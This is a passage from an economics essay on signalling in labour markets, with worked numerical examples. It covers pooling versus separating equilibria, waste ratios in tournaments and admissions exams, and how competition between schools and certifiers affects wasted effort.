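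*Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry* (Schmidt and Buell, 2014) tested the two main rules on 228 people in a laboratory. One player ran a firm, knew whether its market was big or small, and chose how many stores to open. Another player, an investor, saw only the number of stores and put a value on the firm. In one scenario, a firm could reveal its type by opening seven stores in a big market or four in a small one, earning 67 or 52 cents respectively. If both types opened five stores and the investor valued them at the average, they earned 84 and 63 cents.

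In all six scenarios, both types of firm did better by pooling. Depending on the scenario, 56% to 71% of firms' choices matched undefeated equilibrium, and 17% to 29% matched the intuitive criterion. Random choice would have matched each rule about a third of the time. Earlier experiments had supported the intuitive criterion, but none had tested it against undefeated equilibrium.

These results favour pooling in situations like the bottom row of the table, where signalling would hurt everyone. They are less informative about the range between one half and two thirds, where able workers gain by signalling and the others lose. The game also had only one investor responding to each firm, so no other investor could attract the better firms with a rival offer.

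### Trying workers out instead

Perri compares signalling with permanent pooling, but employers could also hire everyone and dismiss people who turn out to do harm. He quotes Gary Becker's remark that a year on the job, or systematic interviews and tests, must be a much cheaper way to screen than education.

Suppose 40% of workers are able and employers discover each worker's type after a tenth of a career. Averaged over all workers, surplus is 10 per head during the trial, when everyone is employed, and 40 afterwards, when only the able are. Over the whole career, it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 37, well above the 20 from signalling in a market where employers never learn.

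However, quick discovery also reduces the effort needed to signal, as it did in the sorting case. An effort of 10 would now deter a less able worker and cost an able worker 5. Surplus would be 0.4 × 95 = 38, slightly more than the trial yields. Faster learning reduces the damage and the necessary effort in the same proportion, so all three thresholds stay the same.

Becker's argument is stronger if the credential comes in a fixed size. A four-year degree doesn't get shorter when employers learn faster. If the only available credential costs an able worker 50, signalling still yields 20 and the trial yields 37. The trial works badly in jobs where mistakes are very expensive. If each less able worker destroyed 500 over a career, a trial lasting a tenth of that career would reduce surplus to 10, and the expensive credential, which yields 20, would be the better choice.

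### Productive workers in the wrong job

So far the less able have done damage, but the same calculation applies to people who do useful work in the wrong place. Add 100 to every output in the example, including what people produce outside the job:

| | Skilled job | Unskilled job |
|---|---|---|
| Able worker | 200 | 100 |
| Less able worker | 50 | 100 |

Nobody does damage now, but a less able worker in the skilled job produces 50 when she could produce 100 elsewhere. Society loses 50 by having her there, the same as when she destroyed 50 and would otherwise have produced nothing. The thresholds are still one third, one half and two thirds, because they depend only on the differences between θ_H, θ_L and u. With 40% able, the pool in the skilled job yields 110, signalling yields 120 and the first best is 140. The only change in interpretation is that when fewer than a third of workers are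 able, employers who cannot tell them apart put everyone in the unskilled job instead of hiring nobody.

Arrow had this kind of extension in mind when he objected, in the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Kenneth Arrow* (1995), that Spence's model makes everyone productive "no matter what". He described a person who is productive in job A but no better than anyone else in job B. Education may not create that person's advantage, but it helps employers recognise it. Arrow concluded that education can be "worthwhile even if it does nothing but select".

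Spence had already analysed a two-job model in his 1974 book, largely in response to suggestions from the economists Zvi Griliches and George Stigler. According to Perri, Spence put it in an appendix because the answer was, very roughly, that "signaling may or may not be worth it". Spence allowed many possible signalling thresholds and did not make clear when pooling would occur. Perri assumed the Riley outcome and undefeated equilibrium, and so could say which shares of able workers lead to which result.

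Perri also assumed that both types produce the same amount in the unskilled job. Spence had considered cases where the amounts differ, and the difference matters even when able workers are rare. In the next two cases, 20% of workers are able, everyone would work in the unskilled job if there were no signals, and the other outputs are those in the table.

- If an able worker produces only 60 in the unskilled job, the pooled wage there is 92. With signalling, the able keep 150 and the less able earn 100, so both groups gain. The less able benefit because they no longer share their pay with people who are worse than they are at unskilled work.
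- If an able worker produces 160 in the unskilled job, the pooled wage is 112. The able still prefer to signal and keep 150. But moving to the skilled job raises an able worker's output by only 40, and signalling costs her 50, so surplus falls by 2 per head.

### When too few people prove what they can do

If able workers are bad at the alternative job, there may also be too little signalling. Stiglitz's simplest example of matching is a typist with a comparative advantage in plumbing and a plumber with one in typing. If they swap jobs, the economy gets more typing and more plumbing. But people pay to reveal what they are good at only if they get enough of the benefit.

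Stiglitz analysed a market in which one type of worker can do skilled work, while the other produces nothing in the skilled job but is better at unskilled work. As before, workers can take an accurate test for a fee. Suppose the able are 40% of workers and produce 150 in the skilled job and 20 in the unskilled one, while the less able produce 0 in the skilled job and 100 in the unskilled one. Without tests, employers put everyone in the unskilled job and pay the average output of 68.

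Moving an able worker to the skilled job adds 130 to output, so a test costing 100 would be worth its price. But her pay would rise by only 82, from 68 to 150, so she doesn't take the test. In the unskilled job she earns 48 more than she produces, a subsidy from her colleagues that she would lose by revealing her talent. If all the able took the test, surplus would rise from 68 to 80 per head, and all the benefit would go to the less able.

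At a fee of 60, some able workers take the test. As they leave the unskilled job, the average output of those who remain rises, and so does the wage there. When that wage reaches 90, the remaining able workers have nothing to gain from the test, since 150 − 60 is also 90, so about a fifth of the able workers stay in the wrong job.

Stiglitz showed that subsidizing the test, with the subsidy funded by an equal tax on everyone, can make both groups better off. If the test costs 100 and able workers pay only 45 of it, the tax is 22 per person. Able workers end up with 83 and less able workers with 78, compared with 68 each before.

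Spence's 1981 article, which also has a two-job version, contains a more extreme case. If each type produces the same amount in the job that suits it, employers pay both types the same when they are in the right jobs. An able worker then gains nothing by studying to distinguish herself, however much output is lost when people do the wrong work. As Spence noted, a signalling equilibrium cannot exist in this case. Workers signal because of differences in pay, and those differences can be small even when putting workers in the wrong jobs wastes a lot of output.

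### Losses that only the employer feels

The zero-wage condition in the definition of the screening case separates workers whose employment uses up more than it produces from workers whom employers reject only because their wages would be too high.

A worker can be harmful in this sense just by producing less than it costs to take her on. Perri points to the fixed cost of hiring and training, which the economist Walter Oi analysed in 1962. Suppose training and equipping a worker costs 80, after which an able worker produces 180 and a less able worker 30. Net of that cost, they contribute 100 and −50, as in the example. The trainers' time and the materials are real resources, so employing the less able worker would make society poorer even if she worked for nothing. Harm to customers is also a real loss, but an employer who doesn't have to pay for it may ignore it. This is one argument for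 occupational licensing.

A minimum wage can make a productive worker look harmful. In the sorting case, a less able worker produces 50. If the minimum wage is 60, an employer who recognises her turns her away because hiring her would lose the firm 10. That 10 would have been a transfer from the employer to the worker. At a zero wage, the employer would gain 50 from her work, and society loses that 50 when the employer turns her away.

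When 40% of workers are able, the pooled wage is 70, so the minimum has no effect as long as nobody signals. Surplus is then 70 per head. If able workers do signal, as the intuitive criterion predicts, a less able worker whom employers recognise gets 0 instead of 50. She would now gain 100 by copying the able workers, so the Riley effort rises from 50 to 100. Able workers are left with 50, less able workers have no work, and surplus falls to 20 per head.

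Effort, pay, employment and surplus are then the same as in the screening case. Signalling raised surplus from 10 to 20 in that case by keeping out people who would have done damage, but here it lowers surplus from 70 to 20 by keeping out people who would have done useful work.

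## How much of the gain from signalling does signalling use up?

In the sorting case, an able worker spends 25 on effort to gain 50 from being recognised, and in the screening case she spends 50 to gain 100. Her waste ratio, the share of her gain from recognition that she spends on signalling, is one half in both cases. With two types, the ratio is always 1/g, because the effort that deters a less able worker would cost that worker the whole gain, and the same effort costs an able worker g times less.

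This ratio counts only private gains. In the screening case, signalling raises total surplus when 40% of workers are able and lowers it when 60% are, but the ratio is one half either way.

### A continuous range of ability

Suppose that ability θ can take any value from zero upwards, that no worker does harm, and that workers of different ability choose different levels of effort, so employers can tell them apart. Two numbers then determine the waste ratio.

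- The benefit elasticity β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived ability. A worker whom employers believe to have ability θ gains sθ^β, where s stands for the stakes. If they think she is 1% more able, she gains about β% more.
- The cost elasticity σ measures the able workers' cost advantage. An effort e costs D(e)/θ^σ, where D(e) stands for the difficulty of the task. A worker who is 1% more able finds the same effort about σ% cheaper.

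If pay equals ability, β is 1. If someone twice as able finds the same effort half as costly, as in the sorting example, σ is 1.

The ratio follows in four steps.

1. A worker of ability θ can pass for someone of ability t by making the effort e(t) that such people make. She would then be left with st^β − D(e(t))/θ^σ.
2. In equilibrium she does best by making the effort that matches her own ability. At t = θ, claiming slightly more ability must therefore cost exactly as much as it brings in. This gives sβθ^(β−1) = D′/θ^σ, where D′ is the rate at which D(e(θ)) rises with θ.
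3. Rearranged, this is D′ = sβθ^(β+σ−1). A worker with no ability has nothing to prove and makes no effort. Adding up the increases from zero to θ gives D(e(θ)) = sβθ^(β+σ)/(β + σ).
4. Dividing by θ^σ gives the cost to the worker, which is sθ^β × β/(β + σ). Since she gains sθ^β,

waste ratio = β/(β + σ)

In the textbook case, β and σ are both 1 and workers waste half of what they gain on signalling. Someone of ability 100 earns 100 and spends 50, and someone of ability 20 earns 20 and spends 10. The share is the same for everybody and does not depend on how common each ability is.

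If β rises to 2, the ratio rises to two thirds, because passing for someone slightly better brings a larger reward. If σ rises to 3 instead, the ratio falls to a quarter, because able workers can outdo their imitators more easily. Rough estimates of the elasticities are enough to give a range. If β is 2 and σ is between 1 and 3, workers waste between 40% and 67% of their gains.

The formula assumes that ability starts at zero. Suppose β and σ are both 1 and the least able worker has an ability of 50. Recognition is then worth θ − 50, and the same steps give a waste ratio of (θ + 50)/(2θ). For a worker of ability 100 that is 75%, compared with 50% when the only other type had an ability of 50. The ratio is higher because of the workers in between. The worker of ability 100 has to make more effort than someone of ability 99 would find worthwhile, and that person has to outdo someone of ability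 98.

### Harder exams and higher stakes

Neither the stakes s nor the difficulty D appears in the ratio. If an exam becomes twice as hard for everyone, students aim for lower marks and end up spending as much as before. Similarly, if the cost of effort in the two-type sorting example doubles, to 2e for a less able worker and e for an able one, the effort needed falls from 50 to 25 and still costs the able worker 25. Doubling the stakes also leaves the ratio unchanged, but it doubles the amount wasted.

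This matters for the current debate about university admissions exams. Recent tests, such as the digital version of the American SAT, are shorter and less complex to reduce students' stress, while some critics want harder exams so that universities can be more selective. If the model is right, neither change would necessarily reduce the total cost of competing for places. That cost would fall if exams gave able students a greater advantage, or if the gap between the rewards for being thought good and being thought excellent were smaller.

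The result depends on multiplicative costs, meaning that the cost of signalling is a number that depends on the effort multiplied by a number that depends on the person. An able worker then has the same percentage advantage at every level of effort. A flat charge breaks this condition. Suppose everyone who signals in the sorting example must also pay 20 for the examiners' time they use up. An effort of 30 is now enough to deter a less able worker, and an able worker spends 20 + 15 = 35, which is 70% of her gain. If the gain doubles to 100, the necessary effort is 80 and she spends 20 + 40 = 60, or 60%. The percentage falls as the gain rises because the flat charge, on which she has no advantage, becomes a smaller part of her costs.

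Higher stakes can also raise the waste ratio. Suppose that being recognised as having ability θ is worth sθ, where s measures the stakes, and that effort e costs e²/(θ + e). This cost is close to e²/θ at low levels of effort, so effort costs able people clearly less, but at high levels it is close to e, which is the same for everyone. The waste ratio is about one half when the stakes are very low, 67% when s is 0.75 and 90% when s is about 8, and it approaches 100% as s rises further. An exam might work like this if, beyond a certain point, only hours of practice improve the mark. If the cost is instead e²/θ + e³/θ², able people's advantage grows with effort, and the ratio falls from one half towards one third as the stakes rise.

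An exam's difficulty may also matter if some students are good at taking tests without being especially able. Changing the exam can then affect what the marks measure, as well as how hard students work for them.

### When employers can act on what they learn

In the sorting case, employers treat all workers alike except in pay. Suppose instead that a firm decides how much to invest in each worker, for example in training or equipment. A worker of ability θ who receives an investment x produces αθx^γ, where α is a positive constant and γ lies between 0 and 1. Since investment raises output more when the worker is more able, firms invest more in workers they believe to be more able.

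With α = 2 and γ = ½, the surplus from a worker is 2θ√x − x. It is largest at x = θ², where it equals θ². Firms compete for workers, so the worker receives all of this surplus, and β is 2. In general, β is 1/(1 − γ).

If nobody signals, firms treat everyone as average and the surplus per worker is (E[θ])², where θ is a worker's ability and E is the average over all workers. If firms know each worker's ability, the surplus is E[θ²], which is larger whenever abilities differ. Information about ability therefore has social value here even though every worker is productive.

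Signalling may still cost more than the information is worth. Suppose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and σ is 2.

| | Surplus per worker |
|---|---|
| Firms know everyone's ability at no cost | 33.3 |
| Nobody signals | 25 |
| Everyone signals | 16.7 |

The information is worth 8.3 per worker and signalling costs 16.7. Workers with ability above 7.1, about 29% of the total, still prefer the outcome with signalling.

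In general, separation beats pooling if

σ/(β + σ) > (E[θ])^β / E[θ^β]

The left side is the share of the full-information surplus that remains after signalling. The right side is the share that firms can achieve without any information. When β is 1, the right side is 1 and signalling can never be worthwhile, as in the sorting case.

When β and σ are both 2, the left side is one half, so E[θ²] must be more than twice (E[θ])². Equivalently, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) must exceed 1. For abilities spread evenly from zero it is only 0.58, and signalling would produce a net gain only if σ were above 6. A skewed distribution, with a few people far more able than the rest, can meet this condition. A log-normal distribution meets it if someone one standard deviation above the median (on the logarithmic scale) is more than 2.3 times as able as the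 median worker.

Steeper rewards (a higher β) raise the share that workers waste, but they also make firms lose more by treating everyone as average. With log-normal abilities, the second effect is stronger.

The comparison equates a worker's private gain with the full social value of knowing her ability, which is right only because firms compete away their profits. If customers or colleagues also benefit when firms invest in the right people, separation can be worthwhile even when it fails this test.

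### Matching workers with firms

Information can also decide who works where. *The Theory of Assortative Matching Based on Costly Signals* (Hoppe, Moldovanu and Sela, 2009) analyses markets in which people on both sides differ in quality and send signals. It describes men and women looking for partners, but the model applies equally to workers and firms. If a worker of quality x joins a firm of quality y, each receives xy, so the match produces 2xy. Total output is highest under assortative matching, in which the best workers join the best firms, the next best workers join the next best firms, and so on.

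In this model a given signal costs everyone the same. Able workers signal more because they gain more from a good partner. Moving from a firm of quality 5 to one of quality 6 is worth 10 to a worker of quality 10, but only 2 to a worker of quality 2.

Hoppe and colleagues proved that, in a very large market, signalling uses up exactly half of what each pair produces, however quality is distributed on either side. Half of the additional output from a better match goes to the partner, so competition with rivals on the same side uses up only the other half.

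A worker and a firm can spend different proportions of their shares of the output on signalling. Suppose a worker of quality x ends up at a firm of quality x², so that firms differ more than workers do at the top of the market. The worker then spends two thirds of her share, and the firm spends one third of its share. Workers spend more because they have more to gain by moving up a place.

The alternative to signalling is random matching. When quality has the same distribution on both sides of a large market, signalling does better only if the coefficient of variation of quality exceeds 1, the same threshold as in the investment example. If everyone already knows the firms' quality, only workers need to signal. The waste then falls to a quarter of output and the threshold to 0.58, so signalling and random matching do equally well when quality is spread evenly from zero.

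These thresholds can be misleading in small markets, where signalling uses up less than half of output because the next-best rival may be far behind. In one of Hoppe and colleagues' examples, the coefficient of variation is 0.95, so random matching should be better by these thresholds. That holds for ten or more pairs, but signalling is better with fewer.

Signalling can make every worker worse off, even the best. This happens when there are as many workers as firms and the workers' abilities lie closer to the top of their range than an even spread would put them. An able worker gets more than others do out of any firm she is matched with, so she loses less from random matching than she would from a pooled wage. But she has to signal as long as the others do.

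Hoppe and colleagues treat signals as pure waste. Hopkins (2012), in *Job Market Signaling of Relative Position, or Becker Married to Spence*, allows education to raise output as well as signal ability, and finds that the effect of competition depends on whether wages are flexible or rigid. If wages are flexible, workers of every ability study too much. When more or better workers enter the market, wages and study both fall, which reduces the waste. If wages are rigid, the least able workers study too little, because they ignore the benefit to their employers. More competition then discourages them further, since they have little chance of a good job. In a separating equilibrium of Spence's model, by contrast, changing the number of able workers affects neither wages nor effort.

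### Tournaments

When candidates compete for a fixed number of prizes, more competition means more waste. Suppose N candidates want one job, their abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and σ is 1. The employer hires whoever appears most able. A candidate of ability θ is better than any one rival with probability θ, and better than all N − 1 rivals with probability θ^(N−1). Her expected gain is therefore sθ^(N−1), so β is N − 1 and the waste ratio is (N − 1)/N.

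| Candidates | Waste ratio | Total spent on a job worth 100 | Average spent per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 80% | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 99% | 99 | 1 |

As the number of candidates grows, each spends less because she is less likely to win, but together they spend almost the whole value of the job.

If the winner has ability θ, her best rival's expected ability is θ(N − 1)/N. The ratio, which is the share of her gain that the winner wastes, therefore equals the runner-up's expected ability as a fraction of her own. With many candidates, the runner-up is nearly as good as the winner, so the employer gains little by choosing between them, while the contest uses up nearly everything the job is worth.

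With any fixed number of prizes, the waste tends towards their full value as more candidates enter. Adding prizes reduces the waste, and if the number of prizes grows in step with the number of candidates, part of the value survives. Suppose a university admits half of a very large number of applicants, again with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For an applicant of ability 0.5, the effort needed for admission must use up the full value of a place, or slightly less able applicants would also make that effort. For an applicant of ability 1, it uses up half the value. The average across successful applicants is 69%. If the university admits only one applicant in ten, the average is about 95%.

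These results change when luck helps decide who wins. In the contests that the economist Gordon Tullock analysed in 1980, more effort improves a contestant's chances but does not guarantee victory. If costs rise with the square of effort, identical contestants together waste at most half of the prize, however many there are. Making additional effort more expensive does reduce the waste in such contests, so the case against adjusting an exam's difficulty is weaker where chance strongly affects the outcome.

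All the waste ratios for a continuous range of ability assume that people of different ability choose different levels of effort. Reporting exam results in less detail can reduce the waste. *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions* (Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues, 2025) studies exams that treat all scores within a band as equal and assign the band's seats among those students at random. A student near the top of the band can expect a worse college than before, but she no longer has to outscore everyone else in it. If the band contains enough able students, who would have competed hard with one another, the effort she saves is worth more to her than the better college.

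Using data on Turkish university applicants, Krishna and colleagues estimated that pooling the lowest 63% of scores would raise applicants' utility by about 32% without making any group worse off. The calculation assumes that students agree on which colleges are best and can control their scores exactly. It also treats preparation as a net burden, which is more realistic for cramming than for ordinary schoolwork. But Krishna and colleagues cite a 2024 study of American admissions by Aaron Bodoh-Creed and Brent Hickman, which allowed for preparation that makes students more productive and still found that most of the effort was wasteful for most students.

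## Does competition between schools and certifiers reduce the waste?

In the models so far, employers see how much effort each worker has made. In practice they see a diploma or a list of grades, and the institution that issues it decides what to measure, how much to report and what to charge. Camboni and colleagues add such institutions to Spence's model. They call them schools, but the analysis also applies to testing companies. The model has three stages:

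1. Each school announces a fee and a rule that turns effort into a message to employers. The rule may report effort exactly, separate those who pass from those who fail, or give everyone the same certificate.
2. Students, who know their own type, choose a school (or none) and an effort.
3. Employers see which school a student attended and what message she received, and they bid for her. They know every school's fee and rule, but they don't observe effort directly.

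Schools maximise profit, teach nothing and cost nothing to run. Employers hire only people who have been to school, so anyone who stays away gets 0.

### A school without rivals

In the sorting case, a monopolist school charges 70 and gives everyone the same certificate. All students enrol, nobody makes an effort, and employers pay every graduate the average of 70. This outcome is the first best, and the school keeps the entire surplus.

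In the screening case, the school charges 100 and again reports nothing about effort. Only able students enrol, employers pay them 100, and surplus is 40 per head of population, which is also the first best. The school keeps all of the surplus here too.

The school avoids waste because wasted effort reduces the fees it can charge. If it requires effort that a student would pay 10 to avoid, the student will pay 10 less in fees. A school that collects the whole surplus therefore earns the most by making that surplus as large as possible.

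A fee can keep out the less able even when it is the same for both types. A fee of 100 is worth paying only if employers pay graduates 100, and they will do so only if all graduates are able. If a few less able students enrolled, the wage would fall below the fee and everyone who had enrolled would lose money. At exactly 100, both types are indifferent between enrolling and staying away, and a very small amount of effort is enough to separate them. Suppose the wage is 100, the fee is 98.50, and students must make an effort of 2 to pass. That effort is equivalent to a loss of 1 for an able student, who comes out 0.50 ahead, and a loss of 2 for a less able student, who would end up 0.50 behind.

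### How a fee replaces effort

To keep a less able student out in the screening case, the fee and her effort must together cost her at least 100. If the fee is f, the effort needed is 100 − f, which costs an able student half as much. Surplus per head is therefore

0.4 × [100 − (100 − f)/2] = 20 + 0.2f

| Fee | Effort needed | What an able student keeps | School's income per head of population | Surplus per head |
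|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| 90 | 10 | 5 | 36 | 38 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Effort and fees deter less able students equally well, but effort uses up resources, while a fee only transfers money to the school. Able students still prefer effort, because replacing 10 units of it with a fee of 10 would spare each of them a burden equivalent to only 5 in money.

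### Why the monopolist's outcome is the only one

In the sorting case, the school can never collect more than 70 per head, because that is all the graduates produce, and it can collect 70 only if everyone enrols and nobody makes an effort. This outcome is an equilibrium because students break even and no other policy would earn the school more.

The third step rules out equilibria in which the school earns less. Suppose it charges 69 and requires an effort of 1 to pass, so that passing costs a less able student 70 in all. If some students stayed away, those who passed would be better than average, for one of two reasons:

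- If any less able student finds passing worthwhile, every able student does too, because effort costs her less. The students who stay away are then all less able.
- If no less able student passes, employers regard anyone who passes as able. When nobody at all is expected to pass, this follows from the D1 rule, under which employers attribute an unexpected effort to the type more willing to make it.

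Either way, the wage would be above 70, so everyone would want to enrol. The school therefore earns at least 69 per head. The same argument works with a smaller effort, so the school can get as close to 70 as it likes, and no equilibrium can leave it with less than 70. The proof for the screening case is similar and uses a policy like the one with a fee of 98.50.

### When schools compete

Camboni and colleagues prove that with two or more schools, no equilibrium reaches the first best in either case.

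In the sorting case, suppose several schools charge nothing and give everyone the same certificate, so all students earn 70. One school then introduces a fee of 5 and an examination that takes an effort of 10 to pass, which is equivalent to losing 5 in wages for an able student and 10 for a less able one. If employers assume that those who pass are able, an able student who switches to this school earns 100 and keeps 90 after the fee and effort. Once the able students have switched, employers assume that anyone at the other schools is less able and pay them 50, so the less able switch too. With everyone at the same school, the wage returns to 70. Able students now keep 60 after the fee and effort, and the others keep 55. Both groups are worse off than when they started, while the school earns 5 per student instead of nothing.

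In the screening case, competition first lowers fees. A school that charges slightly less than its rivals and sets a suitable examination can attract all the able students. But every cut in the fee makes enrolment more tempting to the less able, so the pass mark has to rise. When the fee falls by 10, an able student gains only 5, because the extra effort needed to pass offsets the other 5.

In the equilibrium that Camboni and colleagues consider most natural, all schools charge nothing and set the pass mark at the Riley effort, which is 50 in the sorting case and 100 in the screening case.

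| | Sorting, one school | Sorting, competing schools | Screening, one school | Screening, competing schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 70 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Effort of an able student | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| What an able student keeps | 0 | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| What a less able student keeps | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Schools' income per head | 70 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Surplus per head | 70 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Competition lowers total surplus, but no student is worse off than under monopoly. In the sorting case, schools lose 70 per student, of which 60 goes to the student and 10 is wasted. Whether competition is an improvement therefore depends on how much one cares about who receives the surplus.

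A new school cannot easily break this equilibrium by offering an easier examination. Suppose it sets a pass mark of 40 in the sorting case and charges almost nothing. An able student keeps 75 at her current school, so she would switch only for a wage above 95. A less able student keeps 50 and would switch for any wage above 90. Because less able students would switch at a wider range of wages, employers following D1 assume that the new school's graduates are less able and pay them 50, which is too little for anyone to enrol.

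### How much competition it takes

Two schools are not always enough to bring fees down to zero. Camboni and colleagues call competition between n schools fierce if any one of three conditions holds, and they show that fees are then zero in every equilibrium in which all schools behave alike:

- n > 1/λ. A school that undercuts its rivals slightly and reports effort exactly will attract all the able students. With three schools in the running example, this raises its share of the population from a third to at least 40%.
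- nθ_L > average productivity (sorting only). A school can attract everyone by charging just under 50, since even a student whom employers recognise as less able gains from enrolling at that price. Two schools that share at most 70 cannot both be earning more than 35, so one of them would do better to cut its fee.
- −(n − 1)θ_L ≥ θ_H (screening only). Positive fees can last only if many less able students enrol, and if those students do enough damage, graduates' wages no longer cover the fee.

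In the example, two schools are enough in the sorting case because 2 × 50 is more than 70, but the screening case requires three. With two schools in the screening case, the theorem does not rule out positive fees, although the Riley outcome is still an equilibrium.

Even fierce competition can also lead to what Camboni and colleagues call semi-pooling. Schools charge nothing and award a top grade for the Riley effort and a middle grade for some lower effort. All the less able students and some of the able ones take the middle grade. This becomes possible when able students are common, but it cannot happen when only 40% of students are able, because the middle grade would pay at most 70 and an able student can keep 75 by earning the top grade.

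Suppose 80% of students are able in the sorting case and the middle grade requires no effort. If a quarter of the able students take it, the students with that grade produce 75 on average and earn 75. The other able students put in an effort of 50 to get the top grade and also keep 75. Surplus is 75 per head, compared with 70 in the Riley outcome and 90 under monopoly.

This equilibrium depends on an odd threat. If one school tried to attract able students with more detailed grades, students at the other schools would switch to the Riley outcome, which would leave the first school empty. They would do this even though neither the policies nor the mix of students at their own schools had changed. If students don't react this way to a school they don't attend, only the Riley outcome remains an equilibrium.

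### If students cannot pay the full fee

The monopolist's efficiency in the screening case depends on charging 100. Suppose students can pay only up to K, either because they cannot borrow more or because a regulator caps the fee. The school could keep out the less able by adding an examination. With K = 50, an effort of 50 would be enough, and the school would collect 50 from each able student, or 20 per head of population. But it earns more by dropping the examination. Less able students then enrol until the average graduate produces exactly what the school charges:

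(40 − 30α)/(0.4 + 0.6α) = K

where α is the share of less able students who enrol. With K = 50, α is one third. Enrolment rises from 40% to 60% of the population, and the school collects 30 per head instead of 20.

| Most that students can pay | Share of less able students who enrol | Surplus per head under monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 40 |
| 75 | 13% | 36 |
| 50 | one third | 30 |
| 25 | two thirds | 20 |
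| 10 | all | 10 |

Competing schools charge nothing, so K, the limit on what students can pay, doesn't affect them and surplus stays at 20. Monopoly yields more surplus than competition when K is above 25, the same at 25, and less below it. This threshold depends on the able students' cost advantage. If effort cost the less able five times as much as the able, competition would yield a surplus of 32, and monopoly would be better only if K were above about 57.

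With K = 50, surplus is 30 whether the school holds the examination or admits a third of the harmful workers. With K = 25, surplus would be 25 with an examination but is only 20 under the school's actual policy. The monopolist school no longer maximises surplus because it cannot charge able students for the benefit of keeping harmful workers out.

When K is below 10, even the amount of effort becomes unpredictable. All students enrol and pay the maximum, so the school has no financial reason to care how much effort they make. With K = 5, it might require no effort, giving a surplus of 10, or an effort of 5 from everyone, giving a surplus of 6. The same problem arises in the sorting case when K is below 70. With K = 50, a school that requires no effort achieves the first best of 70. But it would earn just as much by requiring an effort of 20 from everyone, which would reduce the surplus to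 54, less than under competition.

Camboni and colleagues assume that the limit on what students can pay is the same for everyone. If it varies, a high fee selects students by wealth as well as ability, whereas an effort requirement is wasteful but poor students can still meet it. Suppose half of each type can pay 100 and the other half nothing. A monopolist would charge 100 and enrol only the richer half of the able students, so surplus would be 20, the same as under competition.

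### If schools can break their promises

The model also assumes that schools stick to the policies they announce and that employers know the fees students actually pay. In the screening case, a school that charges 100 has a strong reason to offer secret discounts. If employers pay every graduate 100 because they expect them all to be able, a private offer of 99 attracts everyone, and the school collects 99 per head instead of 40. Once employers anticipate this, a certificate that doesn't record effort is no longer evidence of ability. The sorting case doesn't have this problem, because everyone already enrols and a discount would only cost the school money.

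A school whose fees are secret can restore employers' trust by setting a visible pass mark high enough that it has nothing to gain from secretly cutting its fee to attract everyone. With a pass mark of 75, an able student who earns 100 will pay up to 62.50, which brings in 25 per person in the population. Attracting everyone would require a fee of 25, which brings in the same amount. Surplus is then 25 instead of 40, but still above the 20 from competition.

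Lu (2025), in *Selling signals*, finds a similar pattern in a model where a buyer signals her type by how much of a good she buys. If the people she wants to impress can see the prices, the seller charges monopoly prices and she buys less than is efficient. If the prices are hidden from them, the seller charges less and she buys more. American colleges that publish a high tuition fee and negotiate financial aid privately seem closer to the hidden-price case, which weakens the claim that a monopolist would avoid wasteful effort.

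A certifier can also break its promise by taking bribes. In the competitive sorting outcome, a less able student would pay up to 50 for a false pass. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certifier who reveals almost nothing faces little risk of bribery, because it has no better report to sell. But when producers choose how much to invest in quality, they have no reason to invest unless the certifier reveals something. In that case, somewhat noisy reports can keep certification honest and lead to more investment than full disclosure would.

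### If graduates are not the only people employers hire

A monopolist can charge 70 for an uninformative certificate only because employers hire nobody without one. Camboni and colleagues defend this assumption for skilled jobs that require education, but also consider an alternative in which people who skip school earn what employers expect them to produce. In the sorting case, the school then has to leave each student with 50, so it can charge only 20. Everyone still enrols and nobody makes an effort, so surplus is still 70, but students would have kept all of it if there were no school. They pay the 20 because employers would assume that anyone who didn't enrol was less able.

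They also consider the case where students' alternatives depend on their type. Suppose an able student could get 24 elsewhere and a less able one nothing. An uninformative school could then charge only 46, since able students would refuse to pay more. If the school instead charges 50 and sets a pass mark of 50, able students keep 25 and the less able keep 0, so both are willing to enrol. The school's income rises from 46 to 50 per head, but surplus falls from 70 to 60. A monopolist can therefore choose the same wasteful examination as competing schools if able students have good enough alternatives.

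The number of worker types matters less under monopoly. If there are many types, the school charges the average output of all productive workers, and only they enrol. Camboni and colleagues expect wasteful effort to persist under competition, but they do not work out all the equilibria.

### How much depends on employers' beliefs

The model would predict almost nothing without a rule for what employers think when a student does something unexpected. In the screening case, any grading policy could persist if the school feared that employers would distrust its graduates after any change. The D1 rule excludes such beliefs. Camboni and colleagues say that the weaker intuitive criterion would leave several possible outcomes even under monopoly. They say another recent test, sequential stability, gives results similar to D1's.

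The D1 rule matters most when able students are common, because able and less able students would then both do better if they pooled, with everyone attending free schools that reported nothing. Under D1, any stricter school would draw the able students away. But most choices in Schmidt and Buell's laboratory experiment favoured pooling in such situations, so competition may cause less waste in these markets than the theorem implies.

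### Certifiers who can see ability

Schools in this model observe only effort, but some certifiers can test quality directly. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) shows that in some of these markets, a monopoly certifier maximizes its profit by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and it can still capture a large share of the surplus.

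In the sorting case, such a certifier could approve everyone who produces at least 50, which includes all workers, and charge 20. A worker without a certificate would look less able and earn 50, while a certified worker earns the average of 70, so everyone pays. The certifier collects 20 from each worker, although the certificate gives employers no new information. Stahl and Strausz (2017) explain that sellers face this pressure to get certified only when they are the ones who pay for certification, because a seller without it then appears to be hiding something. If buyers order the tests, they learn nothing from a missing result.

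Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. If tests are free and measure ability directly, full disclosure does no harm in the sorting case. Able workers earn 100, the others earn 50, and surplus remains 70. In the screening case, full disclosure yields the first best of 40. So competition doesn't have to waste resources. It does in Camboni and colleagues' model because students can prove their ability only through effort. An exam that rewards months of practice resembles their model, while a short work trial or a test that people can't prepare for is closer to Lizzeri's.

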